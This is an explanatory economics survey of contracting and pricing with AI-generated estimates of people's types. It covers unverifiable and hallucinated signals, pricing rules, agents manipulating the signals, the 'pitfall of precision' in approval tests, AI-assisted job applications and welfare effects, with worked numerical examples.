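### Signals that a court cannot see

A score from the buyer's own software is hard to verify. Once the supplier has delivered 6 units under the contract for an accuracy of 0.75, the buyer owes 30 after a "high cost" label and 6 after a "low cost" one. The buyer would therefore always report "low cost", and a supplier who expects this will not sign. For a similar reason, Lobel and colleagues set aside contracts in which a seller hides its prediction and punishes customers whose reports don't match it.

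The buyer can restore trust with a contract under which it earns the same whatever label it reports. If the supplier has already produced, the buyer can do this by money burning, where it spends a fixed total but destroys part of it after an unfavourable label. Gonzalez-Morin and Martimort treat this as a stand-in for the costs of disputes and other waste. With an accuracy of 0.75, the best such contract buys 5 units for a total of 25, of which 20 is destroyed after a "low cost" label. An honest high-cost supplier breaks even, and so does a low-cost one that pretends to be high-cost.

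Each unit of money the buyer might burn lowers the low-cost supplier's rent by 2a − 1 but adds 1 − a to what an honest high-cost supplier must receive. If the two types are equally common, burning money is worthwhile only if the signal's accuracy, a, exceeds two thirds.

If the label arrives before production, it is cheaper for the buyer to change the order and the payment together. In the same example, it could order 6 units for 26.6 after a "high cost" label. After a "low cost" label, it would take 1.45 units and receive about 2 from the supplier. The buyer earns 15.4 either way, so it has no reason to misreport the label.

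| Use of a label with an accuracy of 0.75 | Buyer's average earnings | Largest loss to a supplier |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 0 |
| Private, seen before the offer | 21.33 | 0 |
| Private, seen after production, with money burning | 22.25 | 15 |
| Private, seen after the choice but before production | 23.7 | 7.8 |
| Verifiable, seen after the choice | 25 | 18 |

Gonzalez-Morin and Martimort prove the general version for a continuous range of costs. Burning enough money can deliver the first-best quantities with no rent, but this is never the best contract for a buyer who can still change the order. In well-behaved cases, the best contract burns money only when the signal contradicts the supplier's report so strongly that the buyer orders nothing. On average, the buyer orders more than it would without the signal, but still less than the first-best quantity.

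A neutral third party could also produce the estimate. The buyer then could not misreport it, but the supplier may dispute an unfavourable result. Gode and Singh propose a contract that gives an honest supplier the same payoff after every signal, so it has no reason to dispute the result. A dishonest supplier's payoff still varies with the signal. They show that this contract is at least as good as investigating first, and strictly better if the supplier is risk-averse.

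Most principals nevertheless check first and contract afterwards, as when a bank runs a credit check before offering a loan. Gode and Singh suggest that this is simpler, since the principal needs terms only for the signal it has seen, and more robust, since it doesn't depend on what the agent believes about the signal. They expect later checks where proof is easy and penalties are available. An employer can hire on condition that the applicant proves they have the degree they claim, and a tax authority audits returns after people have filed them.

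## AI signals that are sometimes unrelated to the type

The claim that precise signals can replace screening depends on errors shrinking as the AI system improves. A good estimate is then close to the truth, and a seller can safely price slightly below it, as in the normal-error example. But a hallucinated signal can be any distance from the truth. If the seller's estimate is 0.9 and the customer's value is 0.3, a small discount will not save the sale.

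Two papers work out how a seller should price with such a signal. Lobel and colleagues assume that the seller knows how often the system hallucinates. *Optimal Pricing with Unreliable Signals* assumes that the seller does not know this, but that each customer knows whether the system has real information about them.

### Ignore, follow or cap

Suppose a seller has one item that costs nothing to supply, and customers' values for it are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Without a signal, the best price is 0.5. Half of the customers accept it, so the seller earns 0.25 on average. Now suppose the seller sees an AI signal before setting the price. The signal equals the customer's value 20% of the time, and the other 80% of the time it is a hallucination, drawn at random from the same range.

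The seller's average earnings depend on whether the price p is above the signal:

- At or below the signal, the customer refuses only if the signal is a hallucination and the value is below p. That has a probability of 0.8p, so the seller earns p × (1 − 0.8p), which peaks at a price of 0.625.
- Above the signal, the customer buys only if the signal is a hallucination and the value is at least p. The seller earns 0.8 × p × (1 − p), which peaks at 0.5.

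The table compares three prices at five signals.

| Signal | Earnings at a price of 0.5 | Earnings at a price equal to the signal | Earnings at a price of 0.625 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.200 | 0.092 | 0.188 |
| 0.25 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.188 |
| 0.4 | 0.200 | 0.272 | 0.188 |
| 0.625 | 0.300 | 0.313 | 0.313 |
| 0.9 | 0.300 | 0.252 | 0.313 |

The best rule is therefore to charge 0.5 if the signal is below 0.25, the signal itself if it is between 0.25 and 0.625, and 0.625 if it is above that. Lobel and colleagues prove that the best price follows this pattern for a broad class of value distributions, where the seller ignores low signals, follows middling ones and caps the price for high ones.

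Following a low signal earns the seller little even when the signal is right, so at a signal of 0.1 the seller does better to set a price as if it is wrong. At a signal of 0.9, following would earn a lot from the one customer in five whose signal is right, but it would drive away nearly everyone else. Capping the price at 0.625 still sells to the customer whose signal is right and keeps more of the others. The cap is higher than 0.5 because the seller has some reason to think that the value is high.

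This rule earns 0.270 on average, against 0.25 for a seller who ignores the AI. A seller who always sets the price equal to the signal earns only 0.233, less than one who ignores the AI. Under the rule, the price drops abruptly as the signal rises past the threshold. A customer with a signal of 0.24 is charged 0.5, and one with a signal of 0.26 is charged 0.26. With normal errors alone, the best price rises smoothly with the signal.

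For some distributions, the seller follows the highest signals as well, setting the price equal to the signal. Suppose the density of values falls linearly from 2 at a value of 0 to 0 at a value of 1, and the hallucination rate is 0.77. The seller then charges 0.33 for signals below 0.14, follows signals from 0.14 to 0.56, charges 0.56 for signals from 0.56 to 0.88, and follows signals above 0.88. At a signal of 0.95, charging 0.95 earns 0.220, while charging 0.56 would earn about 0.212. Almost all of the 0.220 comes from customers whose signals are right. Few of the others would have paid even 0.56, so the seller loses little by giving them up. With evenly spread values, following signals above the cap is never profitable because too many customers would accept the capped price.

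### A small error on top

These rules assume that a signal is exactly right unless it is a hallucination. If the other signals contain even a tiny normally distributed error, a seller who follows them loses half of its sales to customers with informative signals, as with any price set at the estimate. In the example, average earnings drop from 0.270 to about 0.254 however small the error is, which removes four fifths of what the AI added to the seller's earnings.

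The discount of σ√(2 ln(b/σ)) from the earlier section restores most of it. With σ = 0.01 and b = 1, the discount is 0.03 and the seller earns about 0.266. The remaining shortfall from the best possible price shrinks at least in proportion to the discount as the error falls. The seller can therefore use the discount to deal with small errors, and ignore or cap the signal to deal with hallucinations.

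The single-customer prices need another adjustment when there are several bidders. Lobel and colleagues study an auction in which each bidder has a personal reserve price based on the AI's signal. The seller discards bids below their reserves and sells to the highest remaining bidder, who pays the larger of their own reserve and the next highest remaining bid. Using the single-customer prices as reserves can earn less than using the signals themselves. The better design removes the cap for bidders with the highest signals, because losing one bidder costs the seller less when another is ready to buy.

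In simulations with exact or hallucinated signals, auctions of this kind typically earned at least 97% of the best possible revenue among auctions that disclose the signals. When values had a long upper tail, the improvement over simpler rules reached 15 to 20%. With noisy signals and no discount for the noise, the worst results fell to between 56% and 84% of the best possible, depending on the distribution and the noise. With a discount fitted to the noise, the worst results were at least 90%.

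### A seller who does not know the hallucination rate

The hallucination rate is hard to know for a new system, so Lobel and colleagues also look for a price that earns nearly as much as the best one, whatever the rate. Suppose buyers' values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, signals are exact unless hallucinated, and the signal is 0.9. If the signal is certain to be right, a seller who charges p gives up 0.9 − p in revenue. If it is certain to be a hallucination, the best price is 0.5, and the seller gives up 0.25 − p(1 − p). Raising the price from 0.5 towards 0.9 reduces the first loss and increases the second, and the two are equal at p = √(0.9 − 0.25), or about 0.81. At that price the seller gives up at most about 0.094.

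Under the full rule, the seller charges 0.5 for signals below 0.134, the signal itself for signals from 0.134 to 0.5, and √(s − 0.25) for a higher signal s. The cap now rises with the signal but stays below it when the signal is above 0.5. The table gives average earnings under different rules if the true rate is 0, 0.5, 0.8 or 1.

| Pricing rule | Rate 0 | Rate 0.5 | Rate 0.8 | Rate 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
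| Always charge 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Always charge the signal | 0.50 | 0.333 | 0.233 | 0.167 |
| Rule designed for a rate of 0.8 | 0.398 | 0.318 | 0.270 | 0.238 |
| Rule for an unknown rate | 0.466 | 0.337 | 0.260 | 0.208 |
| Best rule for the true rate | 0.50 | 0.342 | 0.270 | 0.25 |

The rule for an unknown rate always earns within 0.042 of the best rule, so a seller doesn't need to know the rate exactly. The seller can also learn the rate from refusals. If it charges 0.5 to customers with a signal of 0.5, 40% of them refuse when the rate is 0.8 and 20% refuse when it is 0.4.

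The hallucination rate may also vary by customer. Lobel and colleagues consider a system that hallucinates more often about customers with unusual values, because its training data include fewer of them. The seller still ignores, follows or caps the signal, but the cap changes with the signal, and the seller may switch several times between following and capping.

### How predictions about individuals go wrong

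Studies of "digital twins", language models that companies use to imitate particular people, give some evidence on the size and shape of these errors. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, gave a model each person's answers to more than 500 questions and asked it to predict that person's responses in 19 new studies. Across 164 outcomes, the twins' answers had an average correlation of about 0.20 with the real ones.

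If signals are either exact or drawn at random from the population, the correlation between signal and type is one minus the hallucination rate. A correlation of 0.20 would therefore correspond to a rate of 0.8, as in the worked example. In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) built twins differently, using people's answers to a long-running German household survey to predict other answers by the same people. The best of their 60 set-ups reached a higher correlation of 0.59, which would correspond to a rate of 0.41. The two correlations are not directly comparable, because Peng and colleagues tested their twins on entirely new studies. Both tests were of survey answers, not of what people would pay.

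We cannot tell from the correlation alone which kind of error a system makes. Measurement noise could also produce a correlation of 0.20, but the error would need a standard deviation about five times that of the true values, and the predictions would be spread about five times as widely as the truth. Random draws from the population would be spread as widely as the truth. Peng and colleagues found that the twins' answers varied less than people's in 154 of the 164 outcomes, which fits neither pattern. The twins were also hardly more accurate than a model given only 14 demographic facts about each person (0.748 against 0.746, where 1 is perfect). Their errors look like a pull towards the typical answer for that kind of person.

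That pull would change the best price. Suppose that the hallucination rate is still 0.8 and true values still run from 0 to 1, but hallucinated signals always fall between 0.25 and 0.75. A signal of 0.9 must then be right, and the seller should charge 0.9. A signal between 0.25 and 0.75 is a hallucination with probability 0.89. Within that range, the seller should charge 0.5 for signals up to about 0.30, a price equal to the signal for signals from there to 0.56, and 0.56 for higher signals. When a system's hallucinations stay near the middle, the seller should trust its unusual predictions most, whereas in the earlier example the seller should be most cautious about high ones.

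### When the customer knows more about the signal than the seller

In *Optimal Pricing with Unreliable Signals*, the signal is again either exactly the customer's value or an unrelated draw from the population. The seller does not know which it is, or the odds. The customer knows which it is but does not see the signal. For example, someone who has shopped for years through a logged-in account may expect an accurate signal, while someone who blocks tracking may expect a generic guess.

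The paper judges a pricing method by two guarantees. Its consistency is the share of the customer's value that the seller is sure to earn when the signal is right. Its robustness compares what the seller is sure to earn when the signal is a hallucination with the best revenue possible without a signal, as a share of the latter. Each is at most 1.

In a simple benchmark, the seller sets the price equal to the signal with some probability and charges the ordinary best price otherwise. Using the signal 70% of the time gives a consistency of 0.7 and a robustness of 0.3, and the two add up to 1 whatever the probability. Since the customer sees the price, this in effect makes the signal public. The paper shows that the seller can guarantee far more by keeping the signal private. The table gives values from its formula for the best possible trade-off.

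| Consistency | Robustness with the public signal | Robustness with a private signal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.97 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.87 |
| 0.822 | 0.178 | 0.822 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

A seller can guarantee the same fraction in both cases, about 0.822, compared with 0.5 from the coin toss. These figures are for the least favourable distribution of values, and many distributions allow more.

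With evenly spread values, the seller can achieve 1 on both measures by setting the price equal to the signal and hiding that price until the customer has agreed to buy. A customer who knows that the signal is right expects to pay exactly their own value and is just willing to agree. A customer who knows that it is a hallucination expects to pay 0.5 on average and agrees only if their value is at least 0.5, which has the same effect as charging the best ordinary price. At a hallucination rate of 0.8, the seller earns 0.30 on average, compared with 0.270 from the best visible price.

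The method works whenever the average value is no higher than the best ordinary price, although the seller may have to add a fixed amount to the hidden price and waive that amount for customers who can name the signal. If the average value is higher, the seller scales the hidden price down. For example, if the average value is 60 and the best ordinary price is 40, a hidden price of two thirds of the signal keeps the robustness at 1 and gives a consistency of two thirds.

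To guarantee a consistency of 1 for every distribution, the paper uses a guessing game:

1. The seller sets a hidden default price, the most profitable ordinary price that is at least as high as the signal.
2. The customer guesses the signal.
3. If the guess is right, the price drops to the signal. Otherwise the default price stands.
4. The customer sees the price and decides whether to buy.

When the signal is right, the customer can guess it by naming their own value, and pays that value. When it is a hallucination, the customer has practically no chance of guessing it, so the default price applies. If the signal is below the best ordinary price, the default equals the best ordinary price and the seller loses nothing. If the signal is above the best ordinary price, the default is higher than that price, but the seller still earns at least half of the best revenue on average. If values are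 uniformly distributed, the seller keeps 83% of the best revenue after a hallucination.

The customer can now hide both their value and whether the signal is right. In the mechanisms that reach 0.822, customers report both, and a customer whose signal is right must not gain by saying it is wrong. This incentive constraint limits how good a deal the seller can offer customers with hallucinated signals, which is why the two guarantees cannot both be 1 for every distribution.

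Prasad, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Auctions with Price Predictions*, study a seller with unlimited copies of a good and a prediction of the best single price. If bidders must never gain by lying, whatever the others do, no method beats choosing at random between charging the predicted price and running an auction that ignores it. Choosing each with equal probability guarantees half of the best revenue if the prediction is right. If it is wrong and there are many bidders, the guarantee is about a fifth of a slightly easier benchmark. The paper considers a single predicted price because predictions for each bidder need personal data, which sellers often lack when bidders are new or anonymous.

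### How realistic the assumptions are

The methods place different demands on the two sides.

| Method | What the seller must know | What the customer must know | Does the customer see the price before agreeing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore, follow or cap | The distribution of values, the hallucination rate and the size of any small error | Their own value | Yes |
| The version for an unknown rate | The distribution of values | Their own value | Yes |
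| Hidden price equal to the signal | The distribution of values | Their own value, the average value and whether the signal is right | No |
| Guess for a discount | The distribution of values | Their own value | Yes |

The guessing game works under weaker assumptions than the paper makes. A customer who has no idea whether the signal is right can do no better than guess their own value. How well the hidden price works depends more on what customers know. If they know only that 80% of signals are hallucinations, everyone with a value below 0.5 refuses, including those whose signals are right, and the seller's earnings fall from 0.30 to 0.275.

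Customers often know how much data they have given a seller, so they may well know when a system has no data about them. They are less likely to know when a model with their full purchase history has confused it with someone else's, the kind of failure Lobel and colleagues have in mind. The assumption therefore fits missing data better than hallucination proper.

Some mechanisms also require the buyer to know the market. *Pricing with an Informed Buyer* (Tang, Tao and Wang, 2026) studies a seller who knows of only one comparable sale and a buyer who knows the whole market, such as an heir selling a painting to an art dealer. The seller commits to charge 82.3% of the comparable price, which the dealer does not see until after agreeing. For a class of distributions that includes the uniform and the exponential, this guarantees 77% of what a fully informed seller would earn. A dealer can estimate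 the average sale price of similar paintings, but an ordinary shopper may not be able to. Tang and colleagues note that theory does not predict how a buyer who doesn't know the average would behave.

A hidden price also leaves some customers worse off than if they had refused. Someone with a value of 0.6 and a hallucinated signal of 0.9 has agreed to pay 0.9. The seller also has to be bound to the true signal, because once the customer has agreed, the seller would gain by claiming a higher one. The seller in Lobel and colleagues' model has no reason to misreport the signal, because it names a price before the customer decides, and that price is already the most profitable one given the signal.

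The guessing game would also fail if the signal were the customer's value plus even a tiny error, because the customer's guess would never be exactly right and the discount would never apply. The seller would have to accept close guesses and reduce the price, as with the discount for noise above. The hidden price is less affected, since errors that average zero leave the expected price unchanged. *Optimal Pricing with Unreliable Signals* leaves signals between the two extremes to future work.

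Consumer law affects all of these methods, and disclosure rules are spreading. Tjon Akon's *The Calculus of Data Disclosure and Price Acceptance* describes an EU directive that requires sellers to tell consumers when they have personalised a price. TechSpot reports that the New York rule mentioned earlier requires the words "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data." These notices reveal that a signal exists but not its value, so a seller could comply and still keep the value private.

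Outright bans on data-driven pricing go further. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Clean-Up on Aisle Three*, Maryland, Connecticut and New Jersey passed laws on such pricing in 2026, covering food retailers and delivery services in Maryland, groceries in New Jersey, and all retail sellers in Connecticut. In June 2026 New York's legislature passed a bill that would stop businesses from using personal data to set individual consumer prices. The governor has until December 31 to act on it, according to Wilson Sonsini's *New York Legislature Passes Ban on Personalized Pricing* (2026). Under such a ban, a retailer could not use an AI signal built from customers' personal data to charge them different prices, however reliable the signal was.

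## Agents who adapt to the signal

So far we have assumed that the AI's estimate equals the agent's type plus an error that the agent cannot influence. In practice, agents supply much of the data the AI uses. A supplier that expects the buyer to estimate its costs can show invoices from its most expensive source of materials, and a job applicant can have a language model write the letter that an employer's software will score. The precision of the signal then depends on both the AI system and how agents respond to it.

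### Zhang and Zhang on manipulation

Zhang and Zhang extend their model to agents who can shift the signal by an amount Δ, at a cost that rises with Δ. The principal catches a manipulator with probability p and imposes a fine F. In a proposition, they state that contracts can deter manipulation if its costs or the penalties are "sufficiently high". They add that the gain from manipulation falls as the signal's error goes to zero, so simple penalties are then enough.

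Penalties can deter manipulation, but they may have to be very large. In the supplier example, a low-cost supplier gains 12 by passing as a high-cost one. If the buyer catches one manipulator in ten, the fine has to exceed 120, five times the payment of 24 for the order. If the supplier can lose at most that payment, the buyer has to catch more than half of all manipulators.

The claim about precision does not follow from the model. Manipulation adds Δ to the signal on top of the error, so a smaller error leaves Δ unchanged. A principal also relies more on a precise signal. With the weights of 0.50 and 0.94 from the earlier example, a supplier who secretly inflates the AI's estimate by 10 raises the buyer's estimate by 5 when the signal is poor and by 9.4 when it is good. The gain from manipulation could fall if precision made cheating easier to detect, but Zhang and Zhang do not link p to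 the size of the error.

### A test that applicants can work for

*Pitfall of Precision in Noisy Signaling* (Si and Zhou, 2026) studies what happens when a principal's test becomes more precise and agents respond. The principal, such as a university, lender or employer, can only approve or reject.

1. The applicant knows its own type θ and chooses an effort e, which costs it e/θ. Effort is therefore cheaper for higher types.
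2. The principal sees a signal equal to the effort plus an error.
3. The principal approves or rejects. Approval is worth 1 to every applicant. To the principal it is worth v(θ), which is negative for unqualified applicants.

Effort improves the applicant's signal but not their type, as when a student practises for a particular test. The average applicant is not worth approving, so without a signal the principal would reject everyone. In Si and Zhou's numerical example, types are spread evenly from 5 to 15, and approving type θ earns the principal v(θ) = θ − 11. Out of 100 applicants, the 40 with types above 11 are qualified, and a principal that knew every type would approve only them and earn 80.

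The principal approves any signal above some standard. Extra effort raises the chance of passing most when the applicant is close to the standard, so each applicant either does enough to clear it with a margin or does nothing. As the error vanishes, only two equilibria survive:

- Nobody makes an effort, and the principal rejects everyone.
- Applicants above a threshold type make an effort and the rest do not. The threshold is below 11, so some unqualified applicants try too.

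When precision is high, both sides do better in the equilibrium with effort, so Si and Zhou focus on it. In their example, the threshold approaches 7.78 as the error approaches zero. Every applicant above it makes an effort of 7.78, which for the threshold type exactly offsets the value of approval, 1. The principal approves the 40 qualified applicants and 32 unqualified ones, and earns 28 instead of 80.

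The principal would prefer a higher standard but cannot commit to it. If only qualified applicants made an effort, a signal just below the standard would probably come from a qualified applicant who had bad luck, and the principal would want to approve that applicant. Applicants who expect this leniency, including some unqualified ones, have more reason to make an effort. The standard settles at the level where the principal gains nothing on average from approving an applicant who just meets it.

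### Why a better test can lower the principal's earnings

A more precise signal has two direct effects and one strategic effect:

- Applicants who make no effort pass by luck less often.
- Applicants who make an effort fail through bad luck less often.
- Effort pays off more reliably, so more unqualified applicants make it. This is the strategic effect.

The table shows all three in Si and Zhou's example with normal errors, starting from the least precise signal at which this equilibrium exists.

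| Standard deviation of the error | Chance of passing without effort | Chance of passing for a type of 13 | Unqualified applicants who make an effort (out of 60) | Principal's earnings per 100 applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.36 | 5.4% | 82% | 0 | 57.1 |
| 3.2 | 5.0% | 84% | 4 | 58.1 |
| 2.5 | 2.6% | 89% | 20 | 51.0 |
| 2 | 0.8% | 92% | 28 | 38.5 |
| 1.5 | 0.03% | 94% | 32 | 29.6 |
| 1 | almost 0 | 97% | 32 | 28.6 |
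| Close to 0 | 0 | 100% | 32 | 28.3 |

At first, the extra unqualified applicants have types just below 11, so they cost the principal little and the direct effects outweigh that loss. When precision is already high, applicants who make no effort almost never pass and those who make an effort almost always do, so further precision removes little luck. But an unqualified applicant who starts to try goes from almost certain rejection to almost certain approval. By then many of those who try are unqualified, so even reducing bad luck no longer helps the principal. Si and Zhou prove that, beyond some level of precision, every further improvement lowers the principal's earnings, which they call the pitfall of precision.

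In the example, nearly all of the principal's loss occurs before the standard deviation falls to 1.5. Even with the most precise signal, the principal earns 28, whereas it would earn nothing without a signal.

Applicants gain on average from a more precise signal. About 39 in 100 pass when the standard deviation of the signal's error is 3.2, and 72 pass when the error is close to zero. Si and Zhou prove that when the signal is already precise, making it more precise raises the approval rate and, for most common error distributions, the average payoff net of effort. The lowest types lose because they pass by luck less often.

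The same logic can reverse the familiar discrimination against a group that a test measures less precisely. If two groups have the same abilities, members of the less precisely measured group pass less often. But when the test is quite precise for both groups, a principal choosing where to invite applications prefers that group, because fewer of its unqualified members will work to pass.

### Committing to a standard

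The pitfall disappears if the principal can announce a standard in advance and keep to it. The principal then sets the standard high enough that only qualified applicants make an effort. A more precise signal can only draw in more of them, so the principal always benefits. In the example, with a negligible error and a standard of 11, the principal earns close to the full 80. But it has to keep rejecting applicants who fall just short, even though it knows they are qualified.

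Committing to a level of precision also helps, though less. A principal that chose its test publicly would pick a moderately noisy one. If it chose in private, its choice could not affect the applicants' effort, so it would always pick the most precise test available. Applicants would expect this, and the principal would be back in the pitfall.

Competition between applicants can substitute for commitment by the principal. When two applicants compete for one place, the principal does best to choose the one with the higher signal, whether it commits to that rule in advance or decides after seeing the signals. Si and Zhou suggest that a fixed number of places may have the same effect.

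### When more precision always helps

Si and Zhou also give an example without a pitfall. Types are normally distributed, and the agent's reward is the principal's estimate of its type, as when a worker's pay depends on their reputation. The agent's utility falls by ½(e − θ)² when its effort e differs from its type θ.

Each extra unit of effort raises the principal's estimate by w, the weight the normal model puts on the signal, so the agent raises its effort until the marginal cost, e − θ, equals w. All agents inflate their signals by the same amount, which the principal subtracts. A more precise signal increases w, and with it the inflation, but doesn't change the differences between agents. The principal therefore learns as much from each improvement in precision as it would if agents could not influence the signal.

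The two cases differ in the shape of the reward. If the reward rises smoothly with the estimate, the signal's precision affects how much effort everyone makes, but if the principal only approves or rejects, it affects who makes an effort. Si and Zhou's simulations still produce the pitfall when the cost of effort is quadratic and when applicants can choose only between two levels of effort. They conjecture that other decisions with a few discrete outcomes would also produce it. A lender that accepts or declines applicants on a credit score is therefore more exposed to the pitfall than a buyer whose payments rise smoothly with the estimated cost.

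### Giving a score less weight than it deserves

In the linear example, the principal can subtract the inflation only because every agent inflates the signal by the same amount. Frankel and Kartik (2019, 2022), as summarised by Si and Zhou, let agents differ in both quality and ability to game the signal. As the stakes rise, the signal reveals more about gaming ability and less about quality. A principal that can commit to a rule in advance should then rely on the signal less than it would want to after seeing it.

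Suppose that quality and gaming ability are uncorrelated and each have a variance of 1. The principal estimates quality by multiplying the score by a weight β. Agents game more when β is higher, so the score equals quality plus β times gaming ability. A principal that cannot commit to a weight in advance uses the one that best fits the scores it sees, 1/(1 + β²). Setting this equal to β gives β ≈ 0.68, and the mean squared error of the principal's estimates is 0.318.

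If the principal instead commits to a weight of 0.59, agents game the signal less and the error falls to 0.289. But once agents have acted on that commitment, the best-fitting weight is 0.74, so the principal is tempted to break the commitment.

According to Si and Zhou, Ball (2025) extends the model to several features of the agent and finds that the principal prefers a single, noisier score to seeing every feature. This score eases the commitment problem and discourages manipulation. In Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022), agents can falsify a test's inputs at a cost. The best test for the principal includes deliberate randomness, which makes falsification less attractive to low types.

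### What AI has done to written applications

Written job applications show what happens when AI makes manipulation easier. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied 2.7 million applications to about 61,000 coding job posts on Freelancer.com from January 2021 to July 2024. They had a language model score how closely each proposal was tailored to its job post, and used click records to measure how long workers spent on each proposal.

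Proposals were scored on an 18-point scale for how closely they were tailored to the job. Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, a score one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chance of being hired as much as cutting the asking price by $25.67, on jobs with budgets of $30 to $250. Workers who spent longer on their proposals scored higher, and workers with higher scores were more likely to complete the job with a five-star rating. In 2024 the same improvement in the score was worth only $14.85, and the score no longer predicted five-star completion. Proposals written with the platform's AI tool averaged 11.9, against 5.2 for proposals before ChatGPT. Among AI-written proposals, those that took longer scored lower.

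The scores were more spread out than before, so employers could still tell proposals apart, but the differences were less informative about the workers. To isolate the effect on hiring, Galdin and Silbert estimated a model on data from before ChatGPT and simulated a market without written signals. In the simulation, the most able fifth of workers were hired 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

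*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studies the April 2023 launch of the AI tool on the same platform. Only workers on certain paid plans could use the tool, so the paper compares workers with and without access, before and after the launch. Access increased the tailoring of letters by 0.16 standard deviations, and workers who had previously written generic letters improved most.

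After the launch, the link between tailoring and callbacks (the employer contacting the applicant) weakened by 52%. It also weakened by about 36% for letters written without the tool, so employers were discounting letters in general. The link between callbacks and workers' reputation scores grew 22% stronger. Access to the tool seemed to bring workers more callbacks, but that result was not robust, and Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring or wages in the five months after the launch. GPT-4 was released a month before the tool, which complicates the comparison, and Cui and colleagues assume that its effects had settled by the launch.

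AI assistance can make applications more or less informative. Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, had job candidates and entrepreneurs write pitches with and without ChatGPT, and compared evaluators' judgements with the writers' expertise. Access to ChatGPT increased evaluators' errors by 4 to 9% on average. Evaluators also asked for costlier evidence, such as background checks, about 6 to 9% more often. But among writers from non-English-speaking countries, ChatGPT helped experts more than non-experts, and screening became more accurate.

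In a model where AI improves agents' pitches, how well a pitch predicts expertise depends on how closely the AI boost is correlated with expertise. Suppose a pitch equals expertise plus independent noise, each with a variance of 1, so the pitch explains half of the variation in expertise. An AI boost with a variance of 0.25 that is unrelated to expertise adds noise and lowers that share to 44%. If the boost instead has a correlation of 0.4 with expertise, the share rises to 54%.

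Better letters also do not always change decisions. In *Labor Market Signals*, Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues gave 137 students in the Netherlands an hour to write a cover letter to one of four large companies, and let some use ChatGPT 3.5. The companies' recruiters rated the assisted letters more than 0.2 standard deviations higher, and weaker applicants gained the most. But the recruiters were no more likely to offer the assisted applicants an interview. ChatGPT had mostly improved standard passages such as the introduction, while recruiters cared more about clarity and the applicant's motivation.

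In a second experiment, 401 recruiters did no better than chance at telling which letters had been written with AI. This undermines the penalties in Zhang and Zhang's proposition. If the principal cannot tell manipulators from honest agents, it will fine both equally often, and the fines will not deter manipulation.

AI can raise the cost of standing out for the most able applicants, even when employers can still identify them. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) analyses both the companies that sell such assistance and the applicants who buy it. Suppose that being seen as able is worth 12 to any applicant, and that each unit of quality in an application costs an able applicant 2 and a less able one 4. Able applicants then need 3 units, at a cost of 6, because matching them would cost a less able applicant the full 12. If AI reduces the unit costs to 1.2 and 1.5, able applicants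 need 8 units, at a cost of 9.6. The employer learns as much as before, but the applications consume more resources.

Employers can also ask for evidence that AI cannot easily produce, such as a supervised work trial. If they ask for enough of it, able applicants can prove their ability without buying assistance. But Vaccari shows that a modest increase in such checks can leave the employer knowing less, because the AI provider may respond by redesigning its product for less able applicants, who then submit the same applications as able ones.

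## Who gains when the signal gets more precise

Zhang and Zhang also claim that more precise signals raise social welfare, their term for total surplus, and shrink the agent's information rent. This is partly true, because the principal approaches the first-best as the signal's error vanishes.

They go further in their proposition and claim that every improvement in precision raises welfare. In the proof, they compare the agent's chosen effort with the efficient effort and argue that better estimates let the principal bring the two closer together. They then state, without deriving it, that the derivative of welfare with respect to each error variance is negative, which is the proposition itself. They overlook that the principal picks contracts to raise its own earnings, which can mean giving up some trade to pay less rent.

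Zhang and Zhang's own simulation does not support the claim in every market. In competitive markets, AI signals raised welfare for all three ability groups. Under monopoly, they lowered it by 0.55 for high-ability agents and raised it by only 0.09 and 0.02 for the other two groups.

### A better signal with less total surplus

In the supplier example, the buyer sees a "low cost" or "high cost" label, updates its beliefs, and offers the best menu given those beliefs. The table shows the suppliers' average rent and the total surplus for a pool where half of suppliers have low costs and a pool where 80% do.

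| Accuracy | Rent (half low-cost) | Total surplus (half low-cost) | Rent (80% low-cost) | Total surplus (80% low-cost) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.00 | 24.00 | 0 | 25.60 |
| 0.6 | 3.67 | 23.83 | 0.43 | 26.05 |
| 0.75 | 1.33 | 22.67 | 1.33 | 27.77 |
| 0.9 | 0.58 | 24.09 | 0.82 | 28.77 |
| 0.99 | 0.06 | 24.91 | 0.09 | 29.16 |
| 1 | 0 | 25.00 | 0 | 29.20 |

In the even pool, the rent falls steadily, as Zhang and Zhang predict, but total surplus also falls at first. It stays below its no-signal level of 24 until accuracy reaches about 0.89.

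The dip comes from trades lost when the buyer mistakes high-cost suppliers for low-cost ones. With 100 suppliers and an accuracy of 0.75, on average 12.5 of the 50 high-cost suppliers get a "low cost" label and receive no offer they can accept. Without the label, each would have made 4 units and created a surplus of 16, so the loss is 200. The other 37.5 high-cost suppliers now make 5.33 units instead of 4, which adds 1.78 each, or 67 in total. The net loss is 133, or 1.33 per supplier. At an accuracy of 0.9, only 5 high-cost suppliers are mislabeled, which loses 80, while better contracts for the other 45 add 89, for a net gain of 9.

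Up to an accuracy of 0.75, the supplier's rent falls by 2 units for every unit of total surplus that the label destroys, so the buyer gains 1 unit. A bet on a verifiable label that arrives later would avoid the loss of surplus, if the supplier could afford it.

The kind of error matters as much as the number of errors. Consider three labels that are each right for 75 of the 100 suppliers in the even pool:

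- The label in the table misjudges a quarter of each type. Total surplus is 22.67.
- A second label recognises every low-cost supplier but calls half of the high-cost ones "low cost". The buyer cuts their order to 2 units, and total surplus is 23.
- A third label recognises every high-cost supplier but calls half of the low-cost ones "high cost". The buyer orders 5 units from every high-cost supplier, and total surplus is 24.75.

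The third label is also best for the buyer, which earns 22.25, against 21.33 with the first and 21 with the second. With the third label, the buyer never refuses a high-cost supplier by mistake.

### When the agent gains

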